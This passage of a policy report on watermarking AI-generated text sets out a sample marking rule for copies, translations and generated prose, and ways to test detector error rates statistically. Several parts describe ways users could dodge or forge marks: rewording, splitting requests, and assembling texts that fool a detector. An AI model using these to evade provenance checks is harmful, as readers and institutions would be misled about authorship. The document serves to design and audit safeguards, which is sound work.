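The European Commission lists metadata, logging and fingerprints among acceptable marking techniques. It considers less robust metadata sufficient only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the vehicle, so a chatbot that writes essays would need something stronger. It also says that providers should not process information about a text's creator for marking and detection, and should delete other personal data once it is no longer needed for detection. These limits complicate logging, because someone may want to test an essay years after the student wrote it.

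### A sample specification

The sample rule below uses two keys and combines a classifier with checks on the text. It leaves copied text unmarked, gives translations their own mark and treats everything else as generated.

1. **Scope.** This rule covers prose that our models write, in every product and through the API, including prose that one AI agent passes to another. It does not cover source code or a model's reasoning.
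2. **Supplied text.** Supplied text is text or speech that the user gives the model or tells it to fetch. Text that our models wrote earlier in the conversation is not supplied text.
3. **Copies.** An answer is a copy if at least 95% of its words come from the supplied text in the same order, it leaves out no more than 5% of that text, and it keeps the meaning. Copies carry no mark.
4. **Translations.** An answer is a translation if it puts supplied text into another language without adding or omitting a point. Translations carry the transformation mark.
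5. **Other text.** All other text carries the generation mark, which means that the model supplied or substantially changed at least part of the content.
6. **Doubtful cases.** If the software cannot establish that an answer is a copy or a translation, it uses the generation mark. The user's description of the task does not settle the question.
7. **Mixed requests.** Each part of an answer follows the rule for its own kind. If a generated part is shorter than 150 words, any translation in the same answer carries the generation mark too.
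8. **Notice.** The product shows the user which mark each part of an answer carries.

Doubtful cases get the generation mark by default because otherwise a student, for example, could avoid it by making her prompt ambiguous. This default will sometimes mislabel honest work, such as a free translation of a poem, but the user will see this at once from the notice and can ask for a closer version.

Excluding the model's own earlier text stops a user from avoiding the watermark by asking for an essay in Polish and then asking the model to translate it. The user could still paste the Polish essay into a new conversation, but checking supplied text for the provider's own watermark would catch many such cases.

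A provider that puts more weight on users' privacy could change the fourth clause to leave translations unmarked. Classification errors would then matter more, because a summary mistaken for a translation would go unmarked and the provider could breach EU law.

### The specification applied to five requests

The next table applies the sample to five requests. The z-scores come from the one-round formula and the report's earlier illustrative values for freedom of choice, with summaries counted as open prose. With two keys, the detection threshold is a z-score of about 2.58.

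| Request | Mark | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the commas in a 500-word essay | None | 0 |
| Translate a 300-word letter | Transformation | 1.7 |
| Translate the letter and add an 80-word closing paragraph | Generation, on the whole letter | 2.6 |
| Turn notes into a 600-word article | Generation | 6.1 |
| Transcribe an hour's meeting and summarise it in 300 words | None on the transcript, generation on the summary | 4.3 for the summary alone |

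**Fixing commas** is the easiest case if the model does nothing else. If it also rewords a few sentences, the answer may fall below the 95% limit, which allows 25 changed words in this essay. The software can check this as the model writes and switch on the generation key for the remaining text once the changes exceed the limit. The "None" in the table also assumes that the user wrote the essay. If Claude had written it in an earlier conversation, most of the old mark would survive.

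**Translating the letter** leaves a mark that a one-round detector would usually miss, so a provider's decision to exempt translation makes little practical difference for a short letter. The exemption matters more for essays, reports and books.

Short additions like the closing paragraph need special treatment. If only the 80 new words carried the generation mark, a test of the whole letter would have an expected score of about 1.0, and the detector would catch about 6% of such letters. If all 380 words carried the mark, it would catch about half. But a landlord who tested the letter would learn only that some of its content came from the model, when most of it came from the tenant. The tenant could avoid this by asking for the translation and the paragraph in separate answers.

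**Turning notes into an article** always triggers the generation mark. Notes can be hard to distinguish from a draft. A user who supplies 550 words in full sentences and gets back 600 has probably asked for a rewrite, not an expansion. The sample treats rewrites and expansions the same way, so the software doesn't have to distinguish between them.

The meeting produces a transcript and a summary, which belong in separate files. An hour's speech runs to about 9,000 words, and testing the summary together with the transcript would lower the expected score from 4.3 to about 0.8. Because the software has no written original to compare with the transcript, it could run a second speech recogniser on the recording and look for passages where the two disagree, which would reveal sentences that the model had invented.

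### Long conversations

In a long conversation, many small edits can add up to a rewrite. Suppose a user asks for 20 improvements to a 500-word essay, and each one changes a random 4% of the words. Every answer passes the 95% test when compared with the previous version, yet only about 44% of the user's original words remain at the end. The software should therefore compare each answer with the user's original draft. The essay would then fail the test after the second request.

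Even if every round of edits is watermarked, the final essay might not be detectable. Each round changes the seeds for the words that follow the edits, which weakens the marks from earlier rounds. If the seeds use runs of five words and the model chooses each new word as freely as in open-ended prose, the final essay's expected score is only about 1.2. A lenient rule for gradual edits would therefore lose little evidence compared with universal marking.

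The text a user supplies can also be spread across a conversation. A user might describe a dispute with her landlord over ten messages and then ask for a letter. She supplied the facts, but she never put them in order or chose what to stress in a text of her own. Under the sample rule, the letter counts as generated because there is no original that it translates or copies.

### Agents

An AI agent carries out a job in many steps, often with tools and other agents. Suppose a company asks one to prepare its Polish catalogue for British customers. The agent translates 400 product descriptions, converts the measurements, writes descriptions for 30 products that had none and emails a report to the sales team. No single label fits the whole job, so the software has to apply the rule to each piece of text as an agent writes it. The 400 translated descriptions would carry the transformation mark,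 and the 30 new ones and the report would carry the generation mark.

EU law requires fewer marks than this. According to the European Commission, the duty to mark does not cover an AI agent's reasoning, its web requests or messages sent only between machines. In some closed production workflows, such as for a film or advertisement, only the final output needs a mark.

A provider that relied on the machine-to-machine exclusion could let generated text reach customers without a mark. Suppose one agent writes the 30 new descriptions and sends them to a second agent, which copies them into the catalogue. If the first agent writes without the key because no person will see its message, the second can't add a mark, since copying leaves it no choice of words. The sample therefore covers prose that passes between agents. If the first agent uses the right key, the mark survives the copying because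 the words and their order stay the same.

Agents often fetch their own sources, such as a supplier's web page that needs translating. Under the sample, the page counts as supplied text if the user told the agent to fetch it. The user doesn't need to have written the page, because the transformation mark doesn't indicate who wrote the original. If the agent chose the page, the case for the transformation mark is weaker, because choosing sources is part of deciding what a text will contain.

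### OpenAI's rule for transforming supplied content

OpenAI has published a rule for a different problem that shows how a lab can define transformation. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how its models should behave, allows them to translate, paraphrase, summarise, format or correct text that the user supplies, even if they would normally have to refuse to produce such content. The entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates to the Model Spec mention no change to this exception.

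OpenAI's central condition is that the model "should only output material drawn from the user's own input". The model must not fill in missing parts, correct dangerous instructions or use a title or web address to retrieve the content. A marking rule can likewise depend on what the model added instead of what the user called the task.

The list of tasks is less suited to a marking rule. OpenAI gives two reasons for the exception. A user who already has a text gains little dangerous capability from a new version of it, and many simpler tools can translate or check spelling. The first reason applies to summaries as well as translations, so OpenAI can treat them alike. But marking serves readers, who may never have seen the original and can't tell what a summary left out. A marking rule therefore needs a narrower definition of transformation. The second reason does apply to marking, because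 people who want an unmarked translation can already get one elsewhere.

OpenAI excludes web addresses because a user could name a text they don't have and get the model to supply it. Watermarking doesn't raise this risk, so the sample rule can cover a page the user told an agent to fetch.

The two rules also differ in what applies them. The model applies the Model Spec and can make mistakes. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published behavioural rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A marking rule should not depend on the model, because the sampler and its key are outside the model's control and a prompt can't change how they work. OpenAI gives the transformation rule its highest level of authority, "Root", which neither users nor developers can override. The marking rule needs similar protection from prompts such as "treat this as a translation".

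OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a good case for publishing such rules, arguing that fairness requires people to know why an AI system treats them as it does, so that they can challenge that treatment. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's unpublished criteria for watermarking ChatGPT's answers.

### What a model should say about its own mark

A user who has just had a letter translated may ask the chatbot whether the text is watermarked. The model can't determine this from its answer, because the sampler makes the final choice of each word, and "grey" is the same word whether the sampler used the key or an ordinary random number. Without the key, the model can't calculate the scores afterwards either.

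The model therefore shouldn't answer with a flat "no", just as it shouldn't claim to have detected the mark. It should say what the provider has published about its text and that it hasn't tested this passage. For a letter that Claude has translated, a good answer would be: "Text from this model normally carries a watermark, including translations. I can't see it or tell whether it is detectable in this letter. A detected mark would show that Claude processed the text, not that Claude wrote the original." If Claude only corrected commas, it could add that the mark is probably too faint to detect.

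The model also needs current information, because its training may predate the watermark. Claude Opus 3, released in 2024, is on Anthropic's list of models that support the mark, but it will probably tell users that it has no watermark unless someone gives it the facts. The right answer can also depend on details the model lacks, such as the user's region for ChatGPT, or whether an app built on OpenAI's API has the mark turned on. The provider should include these facts in the instructions it gives the model before each conversation. When they are missing, the model should say it doesn't know whether its text is watermarked.

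If a user asks Claude to write without a watermark, Claude can't switch off the sampler's key and shouldn't say that it has. If the user asks Claude to remove the mark by rewording the text, the sampler will choose the new words with the same key, which adds a new mark. Claude should explain this instead of presenting the rewrite as unmarked.

The software around the model can answer a user's question about whether a text is watermarked better than the model can, because it has access to which key the sampler used. Under the sample specification, the product would show "Translation: transformation mark" beside a translated letter, and the API would return the same information to other companies' apps. The model could then look up the setting when a user asks. This would confirm that the sampler had used the key, but only a detector could show whether a 300-word letter contains enough evidence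 to test positive.

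## How such a rule could be tested

A task-dependent rule requires that generated text be detectable and that the detector flag exempt text no more often than text the model did not process. Each requirement needs its own test, because a provider could meet the first by marking all text or the second by marking none.

If the provider uses two keys, as in the sample specification, the second promise applies to the generation key. The detector may find the transformation mark in a translated essay, but it should report the essay as generated no more often than it does for an essay that a person wrote without AI.

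### What each test has to show

For the first promise, a provider should state a separate detection rate for each text length. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on prose from two open models, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Their detector caught 39% of passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. A provider with a similar detector could not honestly promise to catch most generated texts just over the Code of Practice's 200-token threshold.

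Testing the second promise requires a control group of untouched human text. Suppose the detector is meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts but flags 2% of proofread essays. If it also flags 2% of the uncorrected drafts, the exemption works and the provider has set the threshold too low. If it flags only 1% of the drafts, the proofreading is adding a watermark.

For light proofreading, a test must detect a difference of about one percentage point in the rate of flags. Under the one-round formula, a 500-word essay that a model has lightly proofread without an exemption has an expected z-score of 0.28, which raises the chance of a flag from 1% to about 2%. For a 500-word translation, a missing exemption raises it to about 46%. A test that can distinguish 2% from 1% would therefore also detect a classifier that fails to exempt as few as one translation in 45.

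The test set should include both short and long texts. Short texts are the hardest cases for the first promise and long ones for the second, because a faint watermark becomes easier to detect as the text gets longer. A 10,000-word document that a model lightly proofread without an exemption would test positive about 14% of the time.

### The test set

The table shows the kinds of request to include and the results that the sample specification would require.

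| Kind of request | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Fix the grammar in a 500-word essay | No mark |
| Translation | Put a Polish essay into English | Transformation mark |
| Generation | Write an essay on the partitions of Poland | Generation mark |
| Mixed | Translate a letter, then add 200 words of advice | Transformation mark on the letter, generation mark on the advice |
| Borderline | Translate a slogan so that it works in Britain | Depends on what the model changed |
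| Generation worded as transformation | "Proofread" five bullet points into a two-page article | Generation mark |
| Transformation worded as generation | "Write me an essay in English from this", with a complete Polish essay attached | Transformation mark, if the model adds nothing |

The European Commission's lists of exempt and non-exempt tasks settle many ordinary cases but not the borderline ones. Judges who don't know the detector's result should compare each answer with its source and decide which mark it ought to carry. If they judged the request instead, they would count a correct flag as an error whenever a model was asked only to polish a text but added a point of its own. Where the judges disagree, the testers can choose not to count the case towards the pass mark and publish it as an example of the rule being unclear.

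The supplied texts must be written by people. If a draft already carried the provider's watermark, proofreading would preserve it and the exemption would appear to fail. Texts published before chatbots existed avoid this problem, but a model may have memorised a well-known Polish essay along with its English translation. Reproducing that translation leaves a weaker watermark than translating the essay afresh, so a faulty exemption would appear to work. Testers should therefore commission new texts for some of the sources.

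Each source also needs a matching control. For a proofread essay, the control is the uncorrected draft. For a translation, it is a human translation of the same text, and for a transcript, a stenographer's version of the same recording. If the exempt outputs included many repetitive product catalogues and the controls were all novels, the detector might flag the catalogues more often for reasons unrelated to the exemption.

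The set should cover each task in several languages, because watermark strength varied widely by language in Meta's rephrasing experiments. It should also separate texts that leave the model little choice, such as contracts, from freer ones. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) reports a simulation of a one-round tournament with two groups of texts that had the same length and the same share of replaced words. The detector reached no conclusion on 5% of one group and 52% of the other, because the second group had started with less freedom of choice.

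### Settings and products

Six of Anthropic's older models may not mark text reliably at non-default settings, which a test at default settings would not detect. Testers should therefore vary the temperature, top_p and top_k separately, and include the low temperatures that translation software often uses.

Testers should also run both tests at every setting. At a low temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 might pass the test on exempt text only because it had stopped marking anything. Requesting essays at the same temperature would reveal this, because they would be unmarked too.

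Anthropic marks text at the model level, so its chat app, API and cloud partners should give the same results, and a smaller sample from each would be enough to confirm this. If a provider exempts some products or regions, testers would need to run the full test both where it marks text and where it doesn't. For ChatGPT, they would send the same requests from accounts inside and outside the EU.

### How many outputs the test needs

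Suppose the provider promises a flag rate of 1% on exempt text, and the testers want to notice if it is really 2%. They accept a 5% chance of failing a provider that keeps its promise, and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of catching one whose rate is 2%. The test is one-sided, because only a rate above 1% counts against the provider. The usual approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 793,

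where 1.645 and 0.842 are the z-scores that correspond to 5% and 80%. The testers therefore need about 800 exempt outputs for each task and language.

A rate of 1% produces eight flags on average among 800 outputs, and a rate of 2% produces 16. If the testers fail the provider at 13 flags or more, they have a 6% chance of failing a provider at the promised 1% rate and an 81% chance of catching one at 2%. Raising the limit to 14 flags lowers these chances to 3% and 73%.

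Smaller samples can easily mislead. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) tested two watermark detectors on 300 unmarked texts each, with a threshold meant to flag 1%. One detector flagged six texts (2.0%) and the other flagged one (0.3%). A detector with a true rate of 1% would flag six or more of 300 texts about 8% of the time.

Testing the first promise takes far fewer outputs because the differences that matter are larger. With the same error limits, testers need about 70 generated texts of a given length to tell an 80% detection rate from a promised 90%.

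The calculation for exempt text treats the 1% baseline as known. If testers had to estimate it from an equally large control group, they would need about 1,800 texts of each kind. Providers can avoid this by measuring the baseline on a very large collection, since untouched text doesn't have to be run through the model. Setting the threshold on a small collection is risky. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that their method needs at least 99 unmarked examples to set a 1% threshold. Even with 500, the actual rate in their simulation typically differed from 1% by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, which is half the difference the test is meant to detect.

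#### Why the sources must be independent

The 800 outputs should come from 800 different texts by many writers. If the testers instead had the model proofread each of 80 essays ten times, the ten versions of an essay would share nearly all their words and get nearly the same score. If a writer's own phrasing happened to match the key, all ten would test positive. The 800 outputs would therefore provide little more evidence than 80.

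Ten translations of one essay differ more, but they share names, dates and many stock phrases. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the 800 outputs would carry about as much information as 145 independent ones.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for images, audio and video, also counts independent sources. It calculates that a tester who sees no false detections needs 3,688 sources to claim a rate below 0.1%. By the same calculation, a 1% limit requires 368 texts without a flag. This test is stricter than the 800-output test because the provider has to prove that it keeps its promise, whereas it passes the 800-output test unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A provider whose true rate was exactly 1% would get through 368 texts without a flag only about one time in 40, so it would have to aim for a much lower rate than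 it promised.

#### Many tests at once

Four exempt tasks in five languages make 20 groups and 16,000 outputs. If each group's test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a provider, a provider that keeps every promise still has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The testers could lower the chance of error to 0.25% per group, which would bring the overall chance back to about 5% but require about 1,600 outputs per group. Repeating any failed test with new sources and counting only a second failure would require fewer outputs but miss more real problems. The testers need to choose the method before they see the results.

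### Who can run the test

The provider can run the test most easily. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) commits signatories to test their marking and detection before launch and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. They may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and involving independent experts is optional, so a provider could design, run and grade its own test.

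Outsiders need access to the detector. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and organisations can request access through a form. Under the Code, signatories must give regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations free access with no limit on the number of requests. A university team could therefore submit all 16,000 outputs without paying for detection. Signatories may keep the general public away from text detectors because the results can mislead, but only until more reliable methods emerge. Delbianco and colleagues point out that this creates an awkward incentive, because a less reliable detector justifies tighter restrictions and the provider's own choices partly determine how reliable it is.

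Researchers can't tell from a detector which key the sampler used or how a classifier classified the request. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the AI Act, can require a signatory to provide its compliance documentation and access to the marking system as well as the detector, if they give reasons. An authority could then have the same model translate the same 800 essays with the watermark switched off, which would be a better control group than any human translation.

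Outside testers also have to trust the detector, which the provider runs. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the need for that trust. The provider first commits to one key and states which outputs it will mark, in a signed public record. The tester scrambles each short run of words before sending it. The provider returns a keyed value for each run, with a proof that it used the promised key, and the tester unscrambles the values and calculates the result. The provider never sees the text and cannot return a false value without being detected.

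VOW caught 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens and flagged six of a million unmarked ones, using a threshold meant to flag one unmarked text in 100,000. It uses a green-list watermark, so a provider that uses SynthID-Text would have to adapt it. Luan and colleagues also show a risk of giving everyone exact detection results. They checked candidate wordings against the detector and, without using the key, assembled texts that tested positive. This is a reason to verify who is using a detector, even if researchers may send unlimited requests.

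### What outsiders can learn without the key

People who can only query a model can still look for signs of a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) showed that a limited number of queries can reveal whether a model uses one of three common kinds. A typical test repeatedly asks the model to copy a short run of words and then make a free choice. If the choices depend on which run the model copied, a watermark key is probably influencing them.

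A probe of this kind found no watermark in Claude, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) explains why that doesn't rule one out. The researchers built a version of SynthID-Text that treats every run of words in the prompt as already used and skips the watermark wherever such a run recurs. The probe depends on copying from the prompt, so it could not detect this watermark however many samples they took. They don't know whether Claude works this way.

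If the software skips the mark after word sequences that already appear in the prompt, proofread text would carry even less of a mark than the one-round formula predicts, because a correction usually follows several words copied from the user's draft. A translation from Polish into English would still carry a mark, since its English phrases do not appear in the prompt. A probe without the key cannot detect this difference, as its artificial requests reveal little about how a provider treats real proofreading and translation. Checking a task exemption therefore requires a test with the detector.

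### Publishing error rates by task

A provider could publish its results in a short table. The numbers in this one are invented.

| Text | Number tested | Reported as generated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched English essays, 500 words | 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| Proofread English essays, 500 words | 800 | 1.1% | 0.5% to 2.1% |
| Essays translated from Polish, 500 words | 800 | 2.6% | 1.6% to 4.0% |
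| English summaries, 300 words | 200 | 75% | 68% to 81% |

A teacher could see from the third row that this provider's translation exemption sometimes fails. A publisher could learn from the last row not to treat a missing mark as evidence that a person wrote a summary. Delbianco and colleagues recommend that such documents also identify the model, detector and settings, and list the conditions in which detection fails.

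No provider appears to have published error rates by task. Anthropic gives no rates for translation or proofreading. OpenAI has published some detection rates for its own watermark by length and subject. The Code asks signatories to measure and report accuracy for content of different length, diversity and meaning, but it doesn't mention the user's task or clearly require them to publish the figures. A provider could therefore meet its commitments without schools knowing how often its detector flags translated essays.

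Delbianco and colleagues argue that a detector should never present its score as the probability that AI wrote a text. Anthropic, by contrast, says that when a text fits the key, "one can assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". Delbianco and colleagues' position is safer because, as the example of 1,000 essays showed, that probability also depends on the mix of texts under test, which the detector can't measure. They propose three possible results: the evidence supports the provider's watermark, does not support it, or is inconclusive. In their simulation, with 10% of the words replaced, only 24% of watermarked 200-token texts gave a result that supported the watermark, and about two-thirds were inconclusive.

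People can misunderstand a detector's result even when its error rates are low. The Code suggests that signatories may study this with panels of users. A provider could show 200 teachers a positive result for a translated essay, with its standard explanation, and ask who wrote the original. The share who answered "the model" would directly measure false attribution.

### Testing again after an update

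Switching to a new model can break either promise even if the rule stays the same. If the new model's wording is more predictable, its marks will be weaker and the detector will miss more generated text. If it makes more improvements to the text it translates, more of its translations will contain new material. Delbianco and colleagues would treat any material change to the model, the detector or the way text is split into tokens as a new version that needs fresh calibration.

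Anthropic lists 19 models that support the text watermark, so running all 16,000 requests on each would take 304,000 outputs. A provider could run the full test on a new model and a shorter one, focused on long proofread texts and translations, after smaller updates. Some of the sources should be kept from the engineers who build the classifier, because they might otherwise tune it to the test.

The testers should also keep their outputs and run them through each new version of the detector, because the Code requires a replacement detector to recognise content that the provider marked earlier. If the provider has changed its key, the detector has to check for both the old key and the new one. Each extra key requires a stricter threshold, as separate keys for generation and transformation do, so short marked texts become harder to detect.

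### Disputing a flag

A student accused because of a watermark may say she never used the model. If so, she is claiming a statistical false positive, which the provider can investigate. But if she says she used the model only to translate her own essay, she accepts that the detector was right and disputes the school's interpretation of the result. Only the school can settle that dispute, by looking at her draft and asking her about its argument.

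In both cases, the student needs to know exactly what the school tested. The Code lets a person who runs a test download a digitally signed result with the time, the detector used and a hash of the text. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text, so the student can use it to check that the school tested the essay she submitted. The school has to keep the file and the result, because signatories must delete the text as soon as the test is over. With a system like VOW, an independent reviewer could also recheck the result later without help from the provider.

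To investigate a possible false positive, the provider could score the essay with 1,000 random keys that it has never used. An ordinary text should pass the 1% threshold with about ten of them. If the essay passes with 60, repeated phrases are probably inflating its score, and the provider should withdraw the result. The school should not test several drafts and rely on whichever one is flagged. If the results for five unmarked drafts were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be nearly 5%.

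The Code doesn't give the student a right to any of this, so she depends on the school or a researcher to run a second test. But signatories must follow up substantiated problems that third parties report, and Delbianco and colleagues want providers to monitor reports of false attribution. A provider could let accused people file these reports and publish the number of upheld complaints for each task alongside its error rates.
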